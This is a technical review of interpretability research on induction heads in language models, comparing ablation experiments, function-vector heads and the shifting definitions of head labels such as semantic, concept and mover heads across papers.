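The proposal that induction heads explain in-context learning is hard to pin down because the heads could help in two ways. If they copy text literally, the known mechanism is relevant, but the benefit should be largest where text repeats. Loose matching could explain much more of in-context learning, but researchers don't yet know how the heads do it.

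### Removing induction heads from large models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of experiment that was missing for large models. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score alone, then removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. They note in a footnote that they mean behavioral induction heads, and that "a true induction head must be verified mechanistically".

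They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over 500 long samples of English text. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They tested the models on made-up tasks that training was unlikely to have covered. In one, the model labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In the word tasks, "Foo" might mean a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50.

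| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Center-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word categories, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word categories, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

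Removing ten heads nearly eliminated the model's ability to do two of the letter tasks. The word tasks were more robust, but removing 31 heads lowered scores by about 30 points. On ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads brought accuracy with examples close to accuracy without them.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 when they removed the heads completely. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing the induction pattern rather than anything else the heads do. This is better evidence than removal alone, but it doesn't show how the heads find those tokens.

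These tasks suit induction heads well because the model can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. The answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both appear in the prompt. For the word tasks, the matching has to be loose, because a query about "mango shark" never came with an example such as "mango monkey".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on artificial sequences that models had to learn from the prompt. Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

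By contrast, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing the top three heads *improved* performance. It also chose heads by prefix-matching score, and it used three of the same letter tasks with ten examples, on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. It zeroed attention weights instead of substituting average outputs, and it scored sequences with and without the pattern separately. Removing a few heads could make a model favor one label, which would raise accuracy on one group of sequences and lower it on the other. The results might also differ because this study removed far fewer heads, three instead of ten.

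### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a summary of a task that researchers can extract from a model's attention heads and insert into another prompt to make the model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt scored how much each head contributes to this effect.

1. For a task such as naming capitals, run the model on many prompts, each with ten worked examples, and average the head's output.
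2. Build prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 0.02 to 0.10, the head would score 0.08 on that prompt. The final score is the average over prompts and tasks. This task-role definition covers many tasks at once and identifies heads by their effects, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens.

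Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as that type. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20 heads, so that overlap is one to three heads, compared with an average of 0.4 for two random lists. In the smallest model, the top 2% is a single head, so finding no overlap there means little.

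The two scores are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors. A cutoff of 10% instead of 2% would presumably have produced much more overlap between the two types.

In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages over the task prompts, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. But removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova.

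Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. They concluded that earlier studies had credited induction heads with effects that came from heads belonging to both types.

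The second experiment shows that function-vector heads matter even without strong induction behavior, but its evidence against induction heads is weaker. The spared heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so the model may still have been able to do some induction. The comparison also favors function-vector heads, because they were selected for improving answers on few-shot prompts, while induction heads were selected for attending to particular random tokens. Using different tasks for the final test reduces this advantage, but the prompts have the same format.

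The ranking reversed for the token-loss difference, Δ. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered Δ more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either group had no more effect than removing random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers in a loop. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. The study also measured the damage at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads initially did more damage than removing induction heads, but that damage then roughly leveled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This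 explains much of the reversal, because subtracting the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50 cancels an effect that is about the same size at both positions, so Δ largely misses what function-vector heads contribute.

### Heads that change type

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head shifted from high function-vector scores to high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising.

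Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores that later fall. Induction might be a simple mechanism that these heads later replace with a better one. Or the heads might perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over more functions. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm to in-context learning. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

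Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by discouraging induction during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that completed a pair already seen in the text. In A B C A B, the second A counts towards the loss, but the second B doesn't, because A B has occurred before. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. They call the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once.

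The method suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens, rather than their number, reduced copying. Over the course of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the correct token.

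Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 "abstractive" tasks, which require an answer that the examples don't supply, such as the capital of a country they don't mention. The models scored about the same, 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and Hapax rose to 22.1%. On this version, the two models began to improve at similar times.

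Few-shot learning of this kind doesn't require the usual burst of induction heads. Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for the tasks. This counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, but the Hapax model retained some prefix matching, and a weak form of induction might be enough. The rule also excluded common pairs such as "of the", which a model can learn to predict without induction, so the two models' training differed in more than copying. Both models had low accuracy, 4% to 6% on translation. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

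Δ rose suddenly in the ordinary model but seemed to worsen over training in the Hapax models. When Şahin and colleagues computed Δ only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden rise disappeared, and its Δ no longer differed significantly from the Hapax model's. Most of the rise in Δ that Olsson and colleagues tied to induction heads was therefore probably an improvement in copying.

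### What disabling a head can show

All of these conclusions depend on ablation, which can fail to show that a head matters. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) measured how much induction heads contribute to copying itself, the behavior that defines them. Each test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The "induction gain" is the loss on the first 128 tokens minus the loss on the repeat. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, for a gain of 12.40 nats.

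Wang chose the five heads in each model with the highest induction attention and replaced what they move with its average. He compared them with a larger "community" of heads, which he found by searching the weights for groups whose members read what the others write. The table shows the share of the gain lost with each removal.

| Model | Five top induction heads | Whole community | Heads in community | Random heads, same number as community |
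|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 32 | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 86.2% | 25 | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 | 2.9% |

The five heads account for 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain across models. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo, is the least reliable because that model lost nearly as much when Wang removed 32 random heads, and he treats it as a caveat. Differences in model size don't fully explain the range. Five heads are a smaller share of Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads, than of GPT-2 medium, which has 384, but Pythia-2.8B still lost far more of its gain.

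The better explanation is that other heads can perform the same function. In GPT-2 small, removing the five heads eliminated 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 members of the community eliminated 72.9%. These sum to much more than 100%, so the two groups overlap in what they do. Removing the main previous-token head, 4.11, eliminated only 1.9%. Under the two-head account, this loss should be large unless other heads can supply the same information.

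GPT-2 medium has more than five induction heads, so anyone who removed only the top five and saw copying survive could wrongly conclude that induction heads don't matter for copying. This objection applies less to Yin and Steinhardt's result because they removed up to 20% of the heads. At the other extreme, the community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so finding that the model can't copy without them is not very informative.

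Code meant to remove one head can also remove the wrong numbers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing implementation for GPT-2 small. Each layer of this model joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one list of 768, then multiplies the list by an output matrix that mixes them. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, which deletes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The correct method zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

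On a task that required completing a repeated list of four words, the two methods assigned almost unrelated effects to the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang does not say that any published study of in-context learning made this mistake, but a plausible ranking of heads does not prove that the code works.

With the correct method, the five heads whose removal hurt performance most were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Three are in the first layer, where induction is impossible, and none is among Wang's five induction heads for the same model. Removing one induction head at a time may do little because the others compensate, while many later components depend on the first layer. Even on a copying task, a definition based on the effect of removing single heads would pick out a completely different group from one based on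 attention.

Removing Huang's five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But removing them also hurt performance on arithmetic problems. In a larger run, the extra harm to copying was not significantly greater than for random heads (p = 0.27). The heads affect the model's performance, but these results don't show that they matter for copying in particular.

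The choice of measure can hide effects too. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it may not register a loss of confidence, so Huang used log-probabilities. He also cautions that setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average reduces that problem, but the average depends on the text used to compute it. Crosbie and Shutova used general English, Yin and Steinhardt used task prompts, and Wang used repeated random tokens.

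### Matching the definitions

The table compares the main experiments. In each case "attention" means a ranking by attention on repeated random tokens.

| Study | How it chose heads | Measure | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | Attention and copying on random tokens | Token-loss difference | Remove heads | Large drop, nearly total without MLPs |
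| Crosbie and Shutova | Attention, top 1% or 3% | Few-shot accuracy, labels in prompt | Average output, or block induction attention | Near chance on letter tasks |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Attention, sparing top function-vector heads | Few-shot accuracy | Average output | Same as random heads above 1 billion parameters |
| Yin and Steinhardt | The same | Token-loss difference | Average output | Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads above 345 million parameters |
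| Şahin and colleagues | None | Few-shot accuracy, answers not in prompt | Discourage copying in training | Accuracy retained |
| Wang | Attention, top five | Loss on repeated random tokens | Average output | 3.6% to 63.7% of gain lost |
| Huang | Largest effect when removed singly | Log-probability of copied word | Zero output | 0.41 nats lost on average |

The apparent conflict between Olsson and colleagues (2022) and Yin and Steinhardt mostly disappears when their results are compared on the same measure. Both found that induction heads matter for the token-loss difference, at least at some model sizes. Olsson and colleagues did not test how removing heads affects few-shot accuracy, which is a different measure. The claim that induction heads explain *most* in-context learning in large models is still unsupported on either measure.

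Much of Crosbie and Shutova's conflict with Yin and Steinhardt also goes away. Both found that removing the top induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova count heads that score well on both tests as induction heads, while Yin and Steinhardt set them aside. Neither choice is wrong, but induction heads look essential when these heads are counted and unimportant when they are not. The tasks also differ, since copying a label from a similar example is closer to induction than naming a capital is.

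Other rules for choosing heads would add to the disagreement. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* ranks heads by a copying score and removes the top 2% in each layer, instead of the top 2% in the whole model, so it removes heads even from layers with no real induction heads.

The two studies of letter patterns in Llama models disagree even though they used the same kind of score and the same tasks. One found that removing induction heads ruins performance, and the other found that removing three of them improves it. Applying both removal methods to the same number of heads in one model would show whether the method is responsible. It is also unclear whether induction helps models acquire function-vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt's evidence is based on timing, and Şahin and colleagues weakened induction without eliminating it.

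The mechanism is also an open question. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment shows that large models use attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. None of the experiments in the table tests whether a previous-token head guides that attention in a model with billions of parameters. If something else does, induction heads would be just as important for few-shot tasks, but the small-model circuit would not explain why.

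## How the names have shifted between papers

Since 2022, researchers have given the name "induction head" to heads that fit neither the mechanistic definition nor the behavioral one. They have extended "copying" and "mover" in a similar way.

### Induction without a repeated token

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that connect related words. In a text about a nice pen for writing, such a head would attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice" or "writing".

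They tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. The test has four steps for a pair such as "pen" and "writing".

1. At each position after both words, find the token the head attends to most. Continue only if it is "pen" and its weight is more than 2.2 times the next largest.
2. Convert the output of the OV circuit into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
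3. Keep the tokens that have already appeared in the text, subtract their average probability from each, and set negative results to zero.
4. Divide the result for "writing" by the total for all of these tokens.

$$\text{relation index} = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{related}} - \bar{p})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p})}$$

Suppose four earlier tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. Their average is 0.03. Subtracting it leaves positive values for only the last two tokens, 0.01 and 0.03. If "writing" is the token with 0.06, the relation index is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75.

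The highest averages were close to 0.3 for subject-verb and verb-object pairs, but stayed below 0.1 when an arbitrary token replaced the related word. Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each of seven relations between entities, such as "used for" and "part of".

The definition of a semantic induction head keeps little of the 2022 definition of an induction head. The head still promotes a token from earlier in the text, but no token has to repeat, and the head doesn't have to copy what it attends to. A pure copying head that attends to "pen" promotes "pen", so its relation index for "writing" is zero. So in the simplest cases, a semantic induction head and an ordinary induction head are different heads.

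A head that has learned which words often accompany "pen" could pass the grammatical version of the test without reading the relation from the text. The entity version is safer because Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter, and a model should have no learned association between B and C. The formula is also puzzling because it applies the OV matrix to the vector at the current position, while the description concerns what the head writes when it attends to "pen", which requires the vector at "pen".

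The definition then changes within the same study. Ren and colleagues dropped the 2.2 requirement when they tracked semantic induction heads over training, because few heads attend that sharply in an early model. Some heads' relation indexes began to rise after 1,000 or 2,000 steps, about when the model started labeling examples in the prompt correctly. But the researchers chose heads with a rising index for these plots, so the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks.

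### Copying a word instead of a token

Concept induction heads stay closer to the original idea. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses the name for heads that copy a whole word, and "token induction heads" for those that copy one token at a time. The researchers identified both types by their effect on the model's predictions before turning to the attention scores described earlier.

Take "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again and "w". An altered prompt has different tokens before the line break, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers take a head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and insert it at the same position in the altered prompt. They then measure how much the probability of "ax" rises:

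$$\text{concept copying score} = P(\text{ax} \mid \text{output inserted}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{altered prompt})$$

The score averages this difference over 1,024 names and other phrases. A head that carried only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". The token copying score uses random tokens in place of "waxwing" and measures how much the probability of the first one rises.

The output is inserted one position before the place where the model predicts "ax", so a later head has to carry the information forward. The concept score therefore measures what the rest of the model can do with a head's output, not whether the head directly raises the logit of "ax".

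The effects are small. In Llama-2-7b, the highest concept copying score was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, though that was roughly ten times the next highest. Still, in all four models tested, the effect on the second token of a real word was at least three times the effect on the second token of a random sequence, which suggests that the heads move words and not just runs of tokens.

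Across heads, the token and concept scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Each score correlated moderately with the matching kind of attention. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation was 0.63 between token copying and attention to the next token, and 0.44 between concept copying and attention to the end of the word. A list of heads chosen by attention would therefore differ somewhat from one chosen by effect.

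The better evidence for two types comes from removing heads of each type. The researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list, such as their translations, and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages. Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It copied ordinary English words in either case.

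Removing 32 token heads also made the models paraphrase. Asked to copy a Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension instead. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b and for single-token words, where the next token is also the end of the word.

Taking the outputs of 80 concept heads on a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserting them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, made Llama-2-7b output "child" in Chinese. The project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a "concept lens" built from the concept heads' OV matrices. Applied to the last token of "cardinals", the lens gives words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

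A token induction head is the induction head described in 2022, identified by its effect instead of its attention pattern. A concept induction head also finds an earlier match and copies what followed it, but it copies a larger unit and attends to a different token.

### Three tests for copying

Papers have kept the same definition of "copying head" but have added different tests for it. The eigenvalue test covers the whole vocabulary, Olsson and colleagues' score covers random tokens, and Wang and colleagues' copy score covers only names.

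Three hypothetical heads show how far the results can diverge. The scores follow from the definitions, and nobody has measured such heads.

| Head | Eigenvalue statistic (−1 to 1) | Random-token score (−1 to 1) | Name copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies names and scrambles all other tokens | Near 0 | Near −1 | 100% |
| Sorts tokens into pairs and always promotes the second of the pair | 1 | About 0 | 50% |
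| Lowers the logit of whatever it attends to | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The head in the middle row repeats the two-token table from the eigenvalue discussion across many token pairs. Half of the tokens therefore pass on random text and half fail, although all the eigenvalues are positive.

The name copy score also doesn't distinguish a suppressing head from one that does nothing, since both score 0% unless the researcher reverses the sign.

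The tests also use different inputs. The eigenvalue test starts from raw embeddings, in what Ferrando and colleagues call the "full OV circuit", while the name copy score starts after the first MLP layer. A head that relies on what the MLP adds could therefore have a high name copy score but do poorly on the eigenvalue test.

Some heads that copy in the everyday sense, such as those that attend to " Ralph" and predict "alph", would fail all three tests because passing requires " Ralph" itself in the output. A concept induction head that attends to "ane" and promotes "window" has a similar problem, though it might do well on the names in Wang and colleagues' test because each of those names is a single token.

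### Movers, fetchers and retrieval heads

Later studies applied the idea of a name mover to other tasks, often changing the noun in the label. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected several of these labels in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* to grade automated systems against them.

In GPT-2 small, four "letter movers" complete acronyms. After "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE", they attend to the "O" of "Officer" and copy it. In GPT-2 medium, eleven "mover heads" answer questions about an object's color by copying the color from an earlier list. These heads work much like name movers, but other heads direct their attention differently. S-inhibition heads steer name movers away from the wrong name, while "content gatherers" pass information to the color movers about which object the question refers to.

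Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects in boxes includes 40 heads called "value fetchers", which copy the correct object after a prompt such as "Box F contains the". Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. They checked whether it attended most to the correct object, whether its output favored a wrong one, and whether replacing its value raised the probability of the correct answer. Some of the 40 did not behave as the label implies, so the name may describe the group better than it describes each head.

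In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, by studying how it answers multiple-choice questions. Like name movers, these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token to be copied, here the label of the right answer, and raise its logit. The label is an arbitrary letter, so the model must identify the right answer before the head can copy its label.

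The term "retrieval head" comes from a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues of how models search long documents. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. A head scores a point each time the model writes a token from the hidden sentence and the head attends to that token most. This definition is behavioral and sets no condition on how the head finds the sentence. Ordinary induction heads could score well, because once the model has written the first few words of the sentence, they would attend to the next one.

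The table sets the main names side by side.

| Name | Who defined it | Kind of definition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Elhage and colleagues | Mostly mechanistic | Matching and copying in the weights, with a previous-token head upstream |
| Induction head | Olsson and colleagues | Behavioral | Attention and copying on random tokens |
| Semantic induction head | Ren and colleagues | Mostly behavioral | Attention to one word, output favoring a related one |
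| Token induction head | *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* | Behavioral, by intervention | Rise in the probability of the next random token |
| Concept induction head | *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* | Behavioral, by intervention | Rise in the probability of a word's second token |
| Copying head | Elhage and colleagues | Mechanistic | Positive eigenvalues |
| Name-mover head | Wang and colleagues | Task role, with behavioral and mechanistic checks | Effect on the right name, attention, copy score |
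| Correct-letter head | Lieberum and colleagues | Task role | Attention to the right answer's label and effect on its logit |
| Retrieval head | Wu and colleagues | Behavioral | Attention to the token being copied from a long text |

### One head, several names

The same head can also have different names. The circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected include three for GPT-2 small, covering the name task, acronyms and a "greater-than" task. In the "greater-than" task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Several heads appear in two of these circuits under different names.

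| Head | Name task | Acronyms | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction | Not in circuit | Year identification |
| 6.9 | Induction | Not in circuit | Year identification |
| 5.8 | Induction | Information bridge | Not in circuit |
| 8.11 | Not in circuit | Letter mover | Year identification |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Letter mover | Not in circuit |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Fuzzy previous-token | Not in circuit |

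The year-identification group has eight heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the "32" in "1732". Four of them, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, have the model's four highest induction scores on random tokens. The prompt ends in "17", and the earlier "17" was followed by "32", so an induction head should attend to "32". For at least these four heads, "year identification" appears to be another name for induction.

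A single study can also give one head several labels. In the box-tracking circuit for Llama-7B, head 11.23 is a position transmitter, a position detector and a structure reader. In both Llama models examined in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the top concept induction head is also the top function-vector head by a wide margin.

Here the two names seem to refer to different functions. Inserting the outputs of a group of top concept heads into another translation prompt changed which word the model wrote, while inserting those of top function-vector heads changed the language. Each group contained many heads, so the result doesn't show what the shared head does by itself. Other researchers call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads", which puts the word "induction" back in the name of heads that Yin and Steinhardt had contrasted with induction heads.

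### Labels in later work

Other fields can use a label once it has a citation. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, used induction heads to address a question in linguistics. "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" sounds redundant because "France" appears twice, but it sounds fine after a sentence about philosophy programs in France or Spain and mathematics programs in Germany or France. In their experiment, 72.3% of people supplied the repeated word after such a context, compared with 28.2% after a simple list of the countries.

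Boguraev and colleagues propose that language models attach the context to each "France" and that induction heads then copy the right one. They cite the 2021 and 2022 studies, the concept-head study and the study that introduced function vectors for these heads, but those works define several different kinds of head. The experiments can't easily separate token heads from concept heads, because every item in the model tests was a single token and both kinds of head would attend to the same place.

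Lists of heads are also harder to reuse across papers than names, because head numbers mean nothing in a different model. Boguraev and colleagues tested 12 models, and only two of them, Llama-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, were among the four in the concept-head study. Applying the concept-head label to the other ten requires rerunning a test.

Later papers have also treated published labels as correct answers when testing other methods. Yamagiwa and colleagues used them to evaluate measures of connection between heads, and Haklay and colleagues used them to grade an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the heads and MLPs of a known circuit, ran experiments on each and described its function. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each description to a published one. Across six circuits the agent did fairly well, but no better than a version that was given a fixed set of results and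 ran no experiments.

Some disagreements came from problems with the reference labels. An earlier analysis had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. A head such as 11.23 in Llama-7B, which has three published labels, does not fit well into a scheme with one label per head.

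The models may also have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the name-task circuit, with head numbers, without running anything, though it listed head 2.2 as both a previous-token and a duplicate-token head. GPT-5, the judge, said that head 10.7 lowers the wrong name's logit, but Wang and colleagues had found that it lowers the right one's. Memory can't explain all of the agent's success, because its accuracy fell sharply once random values made up more than 70% of the experimental results.

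Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a check that needs no labels. They swap the query and key weights of two heads, and separately their value and output weights, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If two heads do the same thing, swapping them should change the predictions little. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, then shows whether heads are closer to their own class than to the nearest other class.

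| Circuit | Published classes | Random classes |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Colored objects, GPT-2 medium | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Boxes, Llama-7B | 0.17 | −0.24 |

The published classes beat random ones in every circuit, so they capture some real structure. But the scores are low, and the classes for colored objects are barely coherent. For acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, higher than the published one, although its average grouping scored about zero. The check is biased because two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable whatever they do. It also measures similarity on 40 prompts from one task, so it tests the heads' roles in that task, not their general functions.

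### Proposals for naming

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the 2021 and 2022 induction studies, uses "induction circuit" for the two-head mechanism and "induction head" for any head with the right behavior. This distinction would keep readers from assuming that a head identified by its attention in a large model relies on the small-model mechanism. It would not help with semantic or concept induction heads, which behave differently from the original induction heads.

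Reporting scores instead of classes avoids arbitrary cutoffs. The ablations in the concept-head study, for example, remove progressively more heads from the top of a ranking, which shows how the result depends on the number removed. Scores also suit a head like 9.9, which is a name mover but also attends like an induction head. However, what a score means depends on the test used. A high copying score could mean positive eigenvalues or a name in the top five logits.

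Stating the test along with the name deals with that more directly. "Top 2% by attention on repeated random tokens" is clumsy, but another researcher can use it to find the same heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* partly does this by using "copier heads" for heads ranked by measured effect and "induction heads" for the interpretation. The labels for Pythia-160M's name circuit also separate behavior from role. Its copy-suppression heads all lower the logit of a name they attend to, and are called "positive" or "negative" depending on whether this helps the model answer correctly.

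Researchers could reasonably leave the names loose. Nobody has verified the two-head mechanism in a model with billions of parameters, so a strict mechanistic definition would leave them without a name for the heads they find there. Loose names can also lead to experiments. For example, someone who thinks of translation as a kind of induction has a reason to test whether some heads copy whole words.

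Strict names can also hide similarities. Someone who knew heads 5.5 and 6.9 only as "year identification" heads would have no reason to expect them to help with repeated names, but the vaguer name "induction head" would provide that reason. Loose names cause the most trouble when a researcher applies a result about heads chosen by one test to heads chosen by another.
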